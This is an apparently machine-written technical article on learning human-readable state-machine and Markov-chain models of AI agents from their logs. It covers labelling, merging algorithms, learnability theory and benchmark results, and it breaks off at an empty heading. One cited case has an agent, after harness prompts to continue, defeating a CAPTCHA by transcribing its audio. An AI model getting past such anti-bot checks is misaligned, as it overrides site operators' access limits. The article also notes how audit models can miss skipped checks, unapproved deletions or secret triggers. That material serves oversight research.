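# Inferring human-readable behavioral models of black-box AI agents from their logs

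## Agent logs and the models drawn from them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model reads a task and proposes an action, such as searching a code base or running a command. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then proposes its next action. The harness also determines which tools the model has, what stays in its context, and when a run ends for lack of time or progress. Most harnesses record each run as a trace, which is an ordered record of its messages, tool calls and results. A log is a collection of traces.

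A behavioral model is a compact description, inferred from a log, that summarizes or predicts what the agent does. People want such models partly because there are too many logs to read. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), for example, analyzes 143,209 traces of coding agents. The other reason is that most people who depend on an agent can treat it only as a black box. They see its inputs, actions and outputs but not the weights or internal activations of the language model, so the log is often all they have. A person can read through a diagram with five states or a page of rules, compare it with the log and dispute it.

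### What a log records

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies of agent logs from 2024 to August 2026. They distinguish five kinds of content:

- inputs and results: prompts and replies, the arguments of a tool call and whatever the tool returned
- runtime metadata: timestamps, token counts, cost
- execution context: which agent acted, as part of which workflow, in what state
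- reasoning: plans or rationales that the agent writes out as it goes
- permissions: what the agent had authority to do at that moment

Most logging systems record inputs, results, metadata and context. Fewer record reasoning and permissions, because a wrapper around a tool call captures the arguments and result automatically, while someone has to deliberately expose the reasoning or attach the permission to the action. Two traces may therefore contain the same command to delete a directory, one with the user's authorization and one without, and many logs would not show the difference.

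Wang and colleagues found that logs cover single model and tool calls well but often fail to track work as it passes from one agent or component to another. Most logging code also sits inside the harness, so it misses activity outside the parts that its developers instrumented. A few systems instead record activity at the network or operating-system boundary. They capture more of the outside activity but have trouble matching it to the agent and step that produced it.

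No later analysis can faithfully restore what the log omitted. Some tools try to infer what is missing. Watson, one of the systems in the survey, reconstructs candidate reasoning from an agent's visible inputs and outputs. This reconstruction may be useful, but it is a hypothesis about the run rather than a record of it. Even when an agent recorded its reasoning, researchers disagree about how far to trust it, and they build their models accordingly. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) treat every step as a triple of thought, action and result. Badertdinov and Golubev ignore the thoughts and look only at tool calls and their results.

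### From log entries to an alphabet

Raw log entries are too specific to compare directly. One harness logs a text search as a shell command, another logs it as a call to a dedicated search tool, and the search strings vary. Nearly every method therefore starts with an abstraction, a mapping from raw entries to a small set of action labels called the alphabet.

Take a coding agent that repairs bugs, with an alphabet of four labels (search, edit, test, submit) and a log of three traces:

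1. search, edit, test, submit
2. search, edit, search, edit, test, submit
3. search, edit, submit

The alphabets used for real agents are also small. Bouzenia and Pradel sorted the actions of three repair agents into eight categories, including searching, generating a fix and running tests, and set aside the 8.3% of actions that fitted none. One pattern they list as typical of failed runs is generating fixes without testing along the way. Badertdinov and Golubev use ten categories. Their "unverified termination" measure flags runs in which the agent changed repository files and stopped without a passing test after the change, which would include trace 3.

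That definition refers to a "passing" test, but the four-letter alphabet has a label for running a test and none for its result, so trace 1 might be a careful repair or an agent that saw a failure and submitted anyway. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* that coarse abstractions also admit spurious runs, which match no real execution. If "search" and "test" shared the label "command", for example, a model could no longer rule out an agent that submits straight after a search.

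The labels are also sometimes wrong. Badertdinov and Golubev tested their rule-based labeler on 500 actions, using as a reference only labels that at least five of six language models agreed on. The labeler matched the reference 82.4% of the time on the basic type of action, but only 68.8% on whether an edit created, changed or deleted something. The sample deliberately included many rare and ambiguous commands, so the error rate over the whole corpus is probably lower. However, the reference labels came from models rather than people, so the test would miss any mistake that all six models shared.

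### Policies, state machines and Markov chains

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, given everything that has happened so far. A language model's policy is usually probabilistic, so with the same history the agent can test its work in one run and submit it in the next. Nobody can write out such a policy in full, because the number of possible histories has no practical limit. A behavioral model replaces the full history with a much smaller summary.

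A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states, one of them the start, and labeled transitions between them. Each action moves the machine from one state to another. For the three traces, a natural choice of state is the last action taken. That gives five states (start, search, edit, test, submit) and six transitions: start to search, search to edit, edit back to search, edit to test, edit to submit, and test to submit. The loop between search and edit is easy to see, as is the path that skips the test.

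A Markov chain is a state machine whose transitions have probabilities that depend only on the current state. A test followed two of the log's four edits, another search followed one, and a submission followed one, so the chain leaves the edit state with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Let x be the chance that a run that has just made an edit reaches submission without a test. The agent must either submit at once or search again and return to the edit state, where its chance is again x. So x = 1/4 + x/4, which gives x = 1/3. This agrees with the log, where one run in three had no test.

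Because the chain's transition probabilities depend only on the current state, they are the same on an agent's fifth edit as on its first. The chain therefore cannot represent an agent that becomes more or less careful with every failed attempt.

### The agent and its environment together

A log never shows an agent on its own. Koohestani and colleagues build this into their theory: the probabilities over traces belong to the closed loop of agent and environment. Write hₜ for everything that has happened before step t, uₜ for the action at that step and oₜ for the result that comes back. Then

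P(trace) = ∏ₜ π(uₜ | hₜ) · E(oₜ | hₜ, uₜ)

where π is the policy and E describes how the environment responds: the file system, the test suite, the user. Anyone who counts transitions between labels is estimating a mixture of the two.

Suppose the coding agent always runs the tests if the project has any and otherwise submits, and that the project in trace 3 has none. The chain's 1/4 for "edit, then submit" then measures how many projects lack tests. If every project had tests, the number would drop to zero even though the agent's policy hadn't changed.

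Some methods deliberately model the agent and its environment together. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) labels each state of its Markov chains with a kind of action and the kind of observation that followed. To separate the agent's behavior from the environment's, an analyst has to condition on what the agent had seen, for example by measuring how often it submits without testing when a test suite was available. This works only if the log includes the results of the agent's actions. The formal model for this separation is a Markov decision process, which is similar to a Markov chain but leaves some choices open and assigns probabilities only to what follows them.

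The harness falls somewhere between π and E, and it strongly influences the agent's behavior. In the data of Badertdinov and Golubev, Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with the harness's own editing tool under a generic harness and 92.4% under Claude Code. *CHART* (2026) reports a larger effect in a search agent that had learned in training to issue several searches in parallel. The agent did so on 91% of turns under its training harness, 45% under other harnesses that still included an instruction to search in parallel, and 2% under harnesses without that instruction.

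*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bug in two harnesses. The model Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image, and in both runs it called the image editor GIMP without the command that makes it quit, so the program hung. One harness, PI, sets no time limit on shell commands, so the call never returned and the trace shows no further activity before the 40-minute deadline. The other, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then worked out what was missing, checked its output and finished. A state machine learned from the PI trace would contain a dead end after "run GIMP" because the call never returned, not because the model gave up.

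For this reason Li and colleagues propose marking whether each important step was started by the model unprompted, by the model after a message from the harness, or by the harness itself. In one of their tasks GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and under three harnesses it stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two of the runs ended there. The third harness twice sent a stock message to continue working, and the model then transcribed the audio version and got through. Without the mark, a behavioral model would show that the agent sometimes defeats CAPTCHAs but omit the harness messages that prompted it to do so.

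### Four forms of model

A state machine is one of several ways to describe an agent's log. It lets a reader check the order of actions, including which actions can follow which, where the agent loops, and whether any path reaches "submit" without a test.

A program or rule set gives the conditions under which the agent acts, such as "after an edit, run the tests if the project has any, otherwise submit". A reader can apply it to a new case and see whether the agent does the same.

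Selected examples, also called policy summaries, are a few real traces that a person or an algorithm picks as typical or revealing. Traces 1 and 3 would make a decent pair. The reader can check every command in the selected traces but has to generalize from them without help.

Named clusters are labeled groups of traces. Here, traces 1 and 2 are labeled "tests before submitting" and trace 3 is labeled "submits untested". A reader can check the size of each group and read a few of its traces to see whether the label fits.

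### How to tell a good model from a bad one

The usual measures for judging models drawn from agent logs come from process mining, a field that reconstructs business procedures, such as handling a loan application, from a company's event records. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) treats agent traces as event records of this kind.

Replay fitness is the share of steps in a trace that the model can follow. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) compute it as k/T, where T is the length of the trace and k is the number of steps for which the model has a matching transition, and then average over traces. Precision is how well the model rejects sequences that the agent would not produce. In *Quality Dimensions in Process Discovery*, Buijs, van Dongen and van der Aalst (2013) count the options that the model allows but that never occur in the log.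 Cho and colleagues instead test the model on random sequences and shuffled real ones, and count how many it rejects. Because the formulas differ, a precision of 0.9 on one measure does not correspond to a fixed score on the other.

Held-out data are traces that the analyst excludes from learning and uses only for testing. Besides fitness, one can use them to measure the model's average surprisal in bits per step, which is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the action the agent took. Lower is better. Size is the number of states or rules. It is often used as a proxy for whether a person can use the model because it is easy to count, but usability is a separate property. Testing it requires giving people the model, asking them to predict what the agent will do next, and checking whether they do better than people without it.

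Comparing four models on the three traces in the log and on one new trace shows how these measures conflict. The new trace has an extra loop: search, edit, search, edit, search, edit, test, submit. Replay stops at the first step that the model does not allow.

| Model | States | Fitness on the log | Unseen behavior it allows | Fitness on the new trace | Bits per step on the new trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
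| A single path: search, edit, test, submit | 5 | 0.67 | none | 0.25 | infinite |
| The three traces stored as they are, with shared beginnings | 10 | 1.00 | none | 0.50 | infinite |
| Any action at any time, with equal odds | 1 | 1.00 | everything | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| The Markov chain with the search–edit loop | 5 | 1.00 | more loops, with or without a final test | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The model that allows any action at any time has a name in process mining, the flower model. It is the smallest of the four, its fitness is perfect on old and new traces alike, and it is worthless as a description. In a test in *Precision and Fitness in Object-Centric Process Mining* (2021), a flower model scored 1 on fitness and 0.25 on precision. The stored traces fail in the opposite way: nothing wrong with them on the log, and no room for a run that goes round the loop once more. (The infinite values arise because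 the model gave zero probability to something that happened. In practice analysts reserve a little probability for unseen steps, which makes the penalty large but finite.)

Buijs and colleagues produced such failures on purpose. They ran a search algorithm on 100 simulated loan applications, optimizing one measure at a time. Optimizing fitness alone produced a model with fitness 1.000 and precision 0.341. Optimizing precision alone produced a model that could generate only one sequence, with precision 1.000 and fitness 0.449. Optimizing both produced a model that scored 1.000 on each, more or less by listing the recorded sequences as alternatives, but it was bulky and unlikely to cover any future case. A high score on one measure, or even two, is therefore weak evidence of a model's quality without the others.

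Buijs and colleagues distinguish the log from the system that produced it, and point out that fitness and precision compare the model with the log, although people want to know about the system. For example, the Markov chain gives the run search, edit, search, edit, submit a probability of 1/16, but no trace contains it. If the agent would occasionally do this, the chain has generalized correctly, yet its precision score is lower as a result. If the agent always tests after a second attempt, the chain is wrong. Three traces are too few to tell which is true, though more runs of the agent could. For the same reason, a model can miss behavior that appears only in circumstances the log never covered without scoring any worse on fitness, precision or held-out prediction, as long as the held-out traces come from the same log.

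## How a state machine is learned from traces, and what theory guarantees

The five-state machine for the coding agent came from choosing to let the last action determine the state. Other choices give different machines, many of which also fit the same three traces. Learning algorithms differ mainly in how they make this choice. Most begin with a tree that stores the log exactly, then shrink it by state merging, which joins states that seem to behave alike.

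### From traces to a tree

A prefix tree has one state for every distinct way a trace begins. The learner starts with state 0 and adds the traces one by one. For each trace, it follows existing transitions as far as they match, then adds new states for the remaining events. Trace 1 (search, edit, test, submit) creates states 1 to 4. Trace 2 shares the first search and edit, then branches off with a second search and creates states 5 to 8. Trace 3 adds only one state, for a submission straight after the first edit.

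| State | Actions so far | Visits | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3 | search (3) |
| 1 | search | 3 | edit (3) |
| 2 | search, edit | 3 | test (1), search (1), submit (1) |
| 3 | search, edit, test | 1 | submit (1) |
| 4 | search, edit, test, submit | 1 | end |
| 5 | search, edit, search | 1 | edit (1) |
| 6 | search, edit, search, edit | 1 | test (1) |
| 7 | search, edit, search, edit, test | 1 | submit (1) |
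| 8 | search, edit, search, edit, test, submit | 1 | end |
| 9 | search, edit, submit | 1 | end |

This tree is the previous section's ten-state model, which allowed only the three traces in the log. Exactly one history leads to each state, so the tree keeps all the information about order.

To merge two states, the learner replaces them with one state that has all the incoming and outgoing transitions of both. *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016) explains that this can force further merges. If states 1 and 5 merge, the new state has two transitions labeled "edit", one to state 2 and one to state 6. A deterministic machine can have only one "edit" transition from each state, so states 2 and 6 must also merge, then 3 and 7, then 4 and 8, which reduces the machine from ten states to six.

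### Merging by last action

Cho and colleagues use the simplest rule, which merges all tree states reached by the same action. States 1 and 5 become "search", states 2 and 6 become "edit", states 3 and 7 become "test", and states 4, 8 and 9 become "submit". Together with the start state, the merged model has five states. Adding up the counts on the merged transitions gives the Markov chain from the previous section, where an edit is followed by a test with probability 1/2, a search with probability 1/4 and a submission with probability 1/4. Process miners call this model the directly-follows graph because it records which actions directly follow which.

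The rule needs no settings and only one pass through the tree. The number of states is always the size of the alphabet plus one. Merging removes no transitions, so every trace in the log still replays.

The merge also adds behavior. State 1 comes before the first edit and state 5 after it, so merging them turns the path between them into a loop. *Human in the Loop* (2017) describes this as how state merging generalizes: repeated patterns in the traces become cycles, and a machine with a cycle accepts infinitely many sequences. The merged machine accepts a run with a thousand rounds of search and edit, although no trace in the log has more than two.

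Merging states discards information about earlier steps. The tree keeps a first edit (state 2) apart from a second one (state 6), but the merged machine does not. Suppose an agent deletes files only after getting approval, with a search in between, and that other runs in its log search and then submit without approval. The merged machine has a single "search" state that leads to both "delete" and "submit", so it allows a search followed by a deletion that nobody approved. An auditor could not use this machine to check the approval rule. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this general weakness, noting that an adversarial trace can replay successfully if its pairs of neighboring actions look normal.

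Their algorithm has one more step to remove one-off digressions. It drops any transition that occurred exactly once in the log, unless that transition is the only way out of its state. In the three-trace log, the transitions from "edit" back to "search" and from "edit" to "submit" each occurred once. Dropping them leaves a single path (search, edit, test, submit), and an auditor would conclude that the agent always tests.

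Replay fitness would reveal the problem in such a small log, where it falls to 0.67, but not in a large one. If 999 traces replay completely and the thousandth is trace 3, dropping the untested submission lowers the average fitness only from 1 to 0.9997. For an audit, it is safer to keep rare transitions, or at least to list the ones the filter removed and the traces they came from.

### Comparing futures: k-tails

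Ideally, two histories belong to the same state if the agent's possible behavior over its entire future is the same after both. Last-action merging doesn't check this, since it considers only the agent's most recent action. The k-tails algorithm, which Biermann and Feldman published in 1972, merges two states if the log contains the same continuations of up to k steps after both.

The choice of k changes the result completely, even for three traces:

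| k | States | What the machine allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | any action at any time |
| 1 | 6 | the three traces, plus any number of search–edit rounds, with or without a final test |
| 2 | 7 | the three traces only |

At k = 0 there is nothing to compare, so everything merges into the flower model. At k = 1, states 1 and 5 merge because an edit followed both. States 2 and 6 stay apart because three different actions followed state 2 and only a test followed state 6. The merged search state therefore has two "edit" transitions that lead to different states. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (2025) warns that k-tails can produce such nondeterministic machines because the check stops after k steps. Merging states 2 and 6 removes the nondeterminism and gives the same five-state machine as before. At k = 2, states 1 and 5 stay apart because an untested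 submission came two steps after state 1 but not after state 5. No loop forms, and the machine memorizes the log.

*Heuristic-based Mining of Service Behavioral Models from Interaction Traces* (2020) gives a business example of the same trade-off. From two traces of an ordering service, k-tails with k = 1 inferred a machine in which a premium customer could pay without the order ever shipping and a regular customer could receive an order without paying, though neither had happened in the traces. With k = 2, the algorithm merged fewer states, but the machine still allowed some spurious sequences. Large values of k also take more computation. *PRINS* (2021) reports that one distributed implementation, built for logs of over 100 million events, can become much slower once k reaches 3 because its running time is exponential in k.

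K-tails also considers only which continuations occurred, not how often. At k = 1 it keeps states 2 and 6 apart, although the agent reached state 6 only once and the difference may be due to chance. In a large log, a single odd run can separate two states that otherwise match in thousands of visits.

### Comparing frequencies: Alergia

Alergia, which Carrasco and Oncina introduced in 1994, compares frequencies and makes an allowance for chance. Suppose the agent visited one state n₁ times and took a certain action on x₁ of those visits, and that the numbers for another state are n₂ and x₂. Baumgartner and Verwer (2026), in *PAC learning PDFA from data streams*, give the test as follows. The states may merge if, for every possible next action,

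|x₁/n₁ − x₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

where α is a number that the analyst chooses. The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality. In n independent observations, the observed frequency of an action differs from its true probability by √(ln(2/α)/2n) or more with probability at most α. If the action has the same true probability in both states, then both observed frequencies are within their own margins with probability at least 1 − 2α, and their difference is smaller than the sum of the margins. So α controls the risk of keeping two equivalent states apart, which is at most 2α for each comparison.

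With α = 0.05, the square root is about 1.36. Suppose the agent ran a test on 60 of 100 visits to one state and on 45 of 90 visits to another. The frequencies, 0.60 and 0.50, differ by 0.10. This is below the bound of 1.36 × (1/√100 + 1/√90), or about 0.28, so the states merge. With the same frequencies but 10,000 and 9,000 visits, the bound falls to about 0.028 and the states stay separate.

A merge in Alergia therefore means that the log has not shown a difference between two states, which is much weaker than evidence that there is none. With α = 0.05 and equal numbers of visits, Alergia keeps two states that differ by d in the frequency of some action separate only if each has at least about 7.4/d² visits. If the agent always tests in one state and never in the other, each state needs eight visits. A difference of ten percentage points requires about 740 visits to each state, and a difference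 of one point requires about 74,000. In the three-trace log, no tree state has more than three visits, so every pair passes the compatibility test and Alergia merges the whole tree into the flower model.

α has less influence than the amount of data. Reducing it from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the bound in the first example from 0.28 to 0.40. But α still affects the learned machine, so two analysts who choose different values can get different diagrams from the same log. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) explains that the corresponding parameter in AALpy, an open-source library for learning state machines, determines how aggressively the algorithm merges states.

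Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied AALpy's Markov-chain variant of Alergia to language-model agents. Each state is labeled with the action and the kind of result that followed, and only states with the same label can merge. With actions alone as labels, this variant would turn the three traces into the five-state machine. Given more data, it can keep states with the same label separate if different behavior follows them. For example, it could distinguish a first edit from a second one, which last-action merging never can. They call this inferring latent states. However, they learned each model from only 20 runs, so no state in the prefix tree had more than 20 visits. At α = 0.05, two tree states with 20 visits each merge unless some frequency differs by at least 0.61. Counts grow as states merge, but with logs of this size the method can find only large differences.

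The order of merging also matters, because the algorithm is greedy. In the standard scheme, the learner first accepts the root as a state of the final machine. The states directly below accepted states are candidates. Among the pairs of candidate and accepted states that pass the test, the learner merges the best-scoring pair first. If no candidate can merge, the learner accepts the most visited one as a new state and continues. Merged states pool their counts, so an early mistake affects later comparisons.

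Baumgartner and Verwer tested a remedy on 48 benchmark problems whose traces came from known machines. Their learner reads a stream of traces in batches, and after each batch it undoes all its merges and tries them again with the new data. A streaming version of Alergia that could not undo merges made much larger errors. Extending the test to later steps (up to k = 3), as in k-tails, also helped. To save memory, the streaming learner doesn't extend a branch until enough traces have passed through it. Like the filter of Cho and colleagues, this can remove the rare behavior that an auditor may be looking for.

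### What a log of real runs cannot settle

All these algorithms learn from positive examples, which are sequences the agent produced. Failed runs are therefore also positive examples. A log contains no negative examples, which would be sequences labeled as impossible for the agent to produce.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that this limits every possible learner. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains the theorem and corrects several common misreadings. A "language" here is a set of sequences, such as all the runs an agent can produce. A learner receives examples from the language one at a time, with every member of the language appearing at least once, and guesses the language after each example. It succeeds if it eventually guesses correctly and never changes its guess again. It learns a class of languages if it succeeds on every language in the class, whatever the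 order of the examples.

Suppose agents repeat search and edit for some number of rounds, then test and submit. Let L₁ contain only the run with one round, L₂ the runs with one or two rounds, and so on, and let L∞ contain the runs with any number of rounds. A small state machine can describe each of these sets, but Gold's theorem implies that no single learner can learn all of them.

The proof takes any learner that succeeds on each of L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, and constructs a sequence of examples that makes it fail on L∞. The learner first receives the one-round run repeatedly until it guesses L₁, which it must eventually do because it succeeds on L₁. It then receives runs with one or two rounds until it guesses L₂, then runs with up to three rounds until it guesses L₃, and so on forever. Every run in L∞ eventually appears, so this is a valid presentation of L∞, but the learner changes its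 guess infinitely often and never settles on L∞. A learner that succeeds on all the limited agents must therefore fail on the unlimited one. In practice, if the longest run in a log has seven rounds, the log fits both an agent with a limit of seven and an agent with no limit.

The theorem usually doesn't apply to real agents, strictly speaking, because a harness limits the length of a run and so makes the set of possible runs finite. Johnson gives a learner that succeeds on every finite language by always guessing that the language contains exactly the examples seen so far. For agents, this learner is the prefix tree. But its guess becomes correct only after every possible run has occurred, and with four actions and a limit of 50 steps there are more than 10³⁰ possible sequences.

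Gold's theorem applies to every kind of learner, including those that prefer simple machines and those that treat the absence of an expected run as a hint. It does not imply that learners fail on ordinary data. Its criterion is strict, since the learner has unlimited time but must succeed on every order of examples, including orders that an adversary designed to mislead it. Johnson compares the theorem's relevance for children learning language to that of Gödel's incompleteness theorem for pocket calculators, where the limit is real but far from normal use. Cho and colleagues overstate the theorem when they write that it forces every method that uses only positive examples to trade compactness against fitness. The theorem does not concern the number of states or fitness on a finite log. It does support their more modest conclusion that their method recovers the directly-follows graph of the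 traces and not the process that generated them.

One solution is to restrict the class of languages. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 when this works. Each language in the class must have a finite set of telltale examples, and no strictly smaller language in the class may contain all of them. Machines in which the last action determines what can come next satisfy this condition. With four actions, such a machine has at most 20 transitions (4 from the start and 16 between actions), so only about a million are possible. A few runs that together use every transition of a machine are its telltale examples. Last-action merging finds the right machine as soon as such runs have occurred, but only if the last action determines what can come next. For an agent that behaves differently on its second attempt, the algorithm would settle permanently on a wrong machine.

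Negative examples also make finite-state machines learnable in Gold's sense, along with much richer kinds of grammar. The RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference) algorithm uses them to reject any merge that would make the machine accept a sequence known to be impossible. EDSM, a variation of RPNI, is stricter about merging. When Cho and colleagues ran EDSM on agent traces without negative examples, nothing blocked the merges, and the machine collapsed to a single state.

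Even with both kinds of example, finding the smallest machine that fits them is hard. Baumgartner and Verwer credit Gold with proving in 1978 that the problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for every case would also efficiently solve a large family of other problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. Practical algorithms therefore merge states greedily and accept a machine that may be larger than necessary. Without negative examples, the smallest machine is easy to find but useless, because it is the flower model, which has one state and fits any log.

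### Asking the agent: L*

Learning is much easier when the learner can ask questions. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an unknown machine exactly by putting two kinds of query to a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the machine accepts a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine and asks whether it is correct. If not, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a sequence that one of the two machines accepts and the other rejects. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines these queries and several others.

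*A research agenda for active automata learning* (Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2026) explains L* step by step. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. Each cell records whether the machine accepts the history followed by the continuation.

1. L* fills the cells with membership queries. Histories with identical rows count as the same state.
2. It extends each history by one action. If the extended history has a row unlike all the existing ones, L* has found a new state and adds it.
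3. If two histories have identical rows but differ after the same next action, L* adds a column with the continuation that separates them.
4. When neither problem remains, L* builds a machine from the table and submits it as an equivalence query. It adds any counterexample to the table and returns to step 1.

Queries can settle the question about the coding agent that three traces left open. Suppose it is an agent that may submit untested work after a first edit but never after a second. Two rows of the table would look like this:

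| History | then submit | then test and submit |
|---|---|---|
| search, edit | yes | yes |
| search, edit, search, edit | no | yes |

The two edits now belong to different states because of the "no" entry, a negative example of the kind that a log lacks.

The running time of L* is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Later algorithms such as TTT and L♯ store the answers in trees instead of a table and need fewer queries. Angluin's lower bound shows that the counterexamples are essential. It uses machines over a two-letter alphabet that each accept just one sequence of length n, like a combination lock. Each machine has only n + 2 states, but if the teacher answers "no" to equivalence queries without giving a counterexample, any algorithm may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case. For n = 20, that is 1,048,575 queries to learn a machine with 22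 states. An agent with a secret trigger phrase would be hard to learn for the same reason.

A fixed log can answer only some of these queries. If a sequence is in the log, the answer to the membership query is yes. If it is absent, the agent may be unable to produce it or may just not have done so yet. For an equivalence query, any trace that the machine fails to replay is a counterexample, but the log can never confirm that a machine is correct. A large enough log can still serve as a partial teacher. *Database-assisted automata learning* (2024) presents DAALder, an algorithm that retrieves informative traces from a large database as needed, merges states, looks for errors and starts again with more traces. It ends with a small subset of the database that contains enough information to construct the machine. The algorithm cannot learn about anything missing from the database.

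With a live agent, an analyst can control the task, the user's messages and, in a simulated environment, the results of tool calls. The analyst can stage a history in which a first fix has already failed, then watch what the agent does next. Fortz and colleagues describe membership queries this way, as giving inputs to a system and observing its outputs. The method usually requires resetting the system between queries, which for an agent means starting a fresh session and restoring the environment.

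Basic L* does not handle the probabilistic behavior of language-model agents. One run cannot establish that an agent always behaves the same way. If an agent never submits untested work in 298 independent runs from the same staged history, we can say with 95% confidence that it submits untested work less than 1% of the time. Each "no" in the table therefore requires hundreds of runs and is still only approximate.

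Nobody can answer equivalence queries about a black-box agent with certainty, but Angluin showed that the learner can instead check the proposed machine against random examples. A machine's error rate is the probability that a new random example reveals a mistake. If the learner replaces the i-th equivalence query with (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) random examples, the probability that it ever accepts a machine with an error rate above ε is at most δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first check requires 369 examples and the tenth requires 993. The accepted machine can still be completely wrong about situations that rarely appear in the random examples.

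### How many traces are enough

When only a log is available, a guarantee requires an assumption about where the traces came from, usually that each was drawn independently from the same unchanging source. This avoids the obstacle in Gold's theorem, because no adversary chooses the order of the examples and their frequencies provide information about the source. For example, if a model assigns a run a probability of 1/10 but the run never appears in 1,000 traces, the model is almost certainly wrong.

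Under this assumption, *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* (Carrasco and Oncina, 1999) shows that an algorithm can identify the structure of the smallest probabilistic machine behind a random sample. Baumgartner and Verwer prove a related "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee for their streaming learner. Given enough traces, with high probability, the learned machine assigns probabilities to runs that differ from the true ones by at most ε in total.

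The proof assumes that the traces come from a finite probabilistic machine, which is at best an approximation for a language model with a long memory of the run. "Approximately correct" also allows the learned machine to miss rare events. With ε = 0.01, it can omit a behavior that occurs in one run in 1,000. The number of traces needed also depends on how different the true machine's states are from one another. The most similar pair is the hardest to separate, for the same reason that Alergia needs 74,000 visits to detect a difference of one percentage point.

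Cho and colleagues derive a simpler bound for last-action merging. Their target is the directly-follows graph that an unlimited number of traces from the source would produce. Let r be the number of its transitions, and suppose that each appears in a random trace with probability at least p. The chance that N traces all miss a particular transition is at most (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−Np). The chance that they miss at least one of the r transitions is then at most r · e^(−Np). To bring this down to δ, it is enough to have

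N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

The analyzed log of the coding agent SWE-agent has 51 transitions. With δ = 0.05, ln(51/δ) is about 6.93. If every transition appears in at least 1% of traces, 693 traces are enough. If the rarest transition appears in one trace in 100,000, the bound rises to about 693,000.

The number of traces this formula requires depends only weakly on r, so it hardly matters that an analyst doesn't know how many transitions are missing from the log. SWE-agent's alphabet has 24 labels, which allow at most 600 transitions, and using r = 600 instead of 51 raises the requirement at p = 0.01 only from 693 traces to 939. The requirement depends much more on p, and an analyst can't tell from the log how rare the missing transitions are. It is more honest to choose the number of traces, N, first and then calculate p. With 693 traces and r = 51, one can be 95% confident of having seen every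 transition that occurs in at least 1% of runs, but the bound gives no such assurance for rarer ones.

The bound also conflicts with the filter that drops transitions seen only once, because the bound guarantees only that each transition appears at least once. By the same style of calculation, the risk that some transition appears in fewer than two of 693 traces could be as high as 39%, compared with the intended 5%. About 920 traces would bring it back to 5%. An analyst who wants the guarantee with only 693 traces has to switch the filter off.

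Observing a transition also doesn't establish its probability. According to Cho and colleagues, the error in the estimated probabilities at a state shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of visits. By Hoeffding's inequality, an observed frequency can easily be off by 0.1 after 100 visits.

Agent logs often violate the assumption that traces are independent and come from an unchanged source. Evaluation logs usually contain repeated runs on the same tasks. If a transition occurs only on certain tasks, 700 runs on ten tasks are little more likely to show it than ten runs on ten tasks. Cho and colleagues found that dependence in their data raised the number of traces needed by about 11% on average, but the increase could be much larger for a log with few tasks and many repetitions. The source may also change partway through the log. A new version of the model, a revised prompt in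 the harness or a different group of users can introduce transitions that could not have appeared in earlier traces, so those traces should not count toward N. And if a behavior needs a trigger that never occurs under the conditions in which the log was collected, p is zero and collecting more traces from the same source will not reveal the behavior.

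## Tests of state machines on the traces of language-model agents

In 2026, several groups tested whether a learned machine is useful on a real log, which the theory does not settle. Somebody first has to choose the labels for such a log, and that choice determines much of what the finished machine can show. The groups took their labels from hand-written rules, a language model, a domain expert or a clustering algorithm.

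### One state per action on twelve benchmarks

Cho and colleagues ran last-action merging on twelve public collections of 184 to 8,337 agent traces each. The tasks included coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, and customer service. Rules written for each collection mapped its messages to a set of 6 to 42 labels. The researchers learned the machines from 80% of the traces and held out the rest for testing. The machines had 7 to 43 states, and their average replay fitness on the held-out traces was at least 0.997 in every collection.

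Other algorithms did worse or no better, as their results for the coding agent SWE-agent show:

| Algorithm | States | Fitness on held-out traces |
|---|---|---|
| EDSM | 1 | 1.000 |
| Last-action merging | 25 | 0.999 |
| Alergia | 35 | 0.999 |
| k-tails, k = 1 | 75 | 0.996 |
| k-tails, k = 2 | 333 | 0.971 |
| RPNI, stopped after two minutes | 59,510 | 0.646 |

The larger machines fit worse because they distinguish too many long histories. The 2,000 SWE-agent traces contain 1,730 different label sequences, so a new trace usually follows a path that no earlier trace took in full, and these machines soon have no transition that matches its next label.

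EDSM's single-state machine also has perfect fitness, so precision matters too. On the eight collections of real traces with usable outcome labels, the last-action machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled traces. This test is easier than it sounds, because a machine rejects a trace if it contains even one forbidden pair of neighboring actions. For example, the SWE-agent machine has 51 of 600 possible transitions, so it allows a random next action about one time in twelve, and ten in a row less than one time in a billion.

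Cho and colleagues also made single changes to real traces, which is a harder test. When they deleted one action, the machines rejected between 61% and 98% of the altered traces, depending on the collection. The lowest figure came from a telecom help desk, where 39% of traces with a missing step still replayed completely. Failing to detect a missing step is the most important kind of error for an auditor checking whether an agent skipped a required check.

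### What the states record

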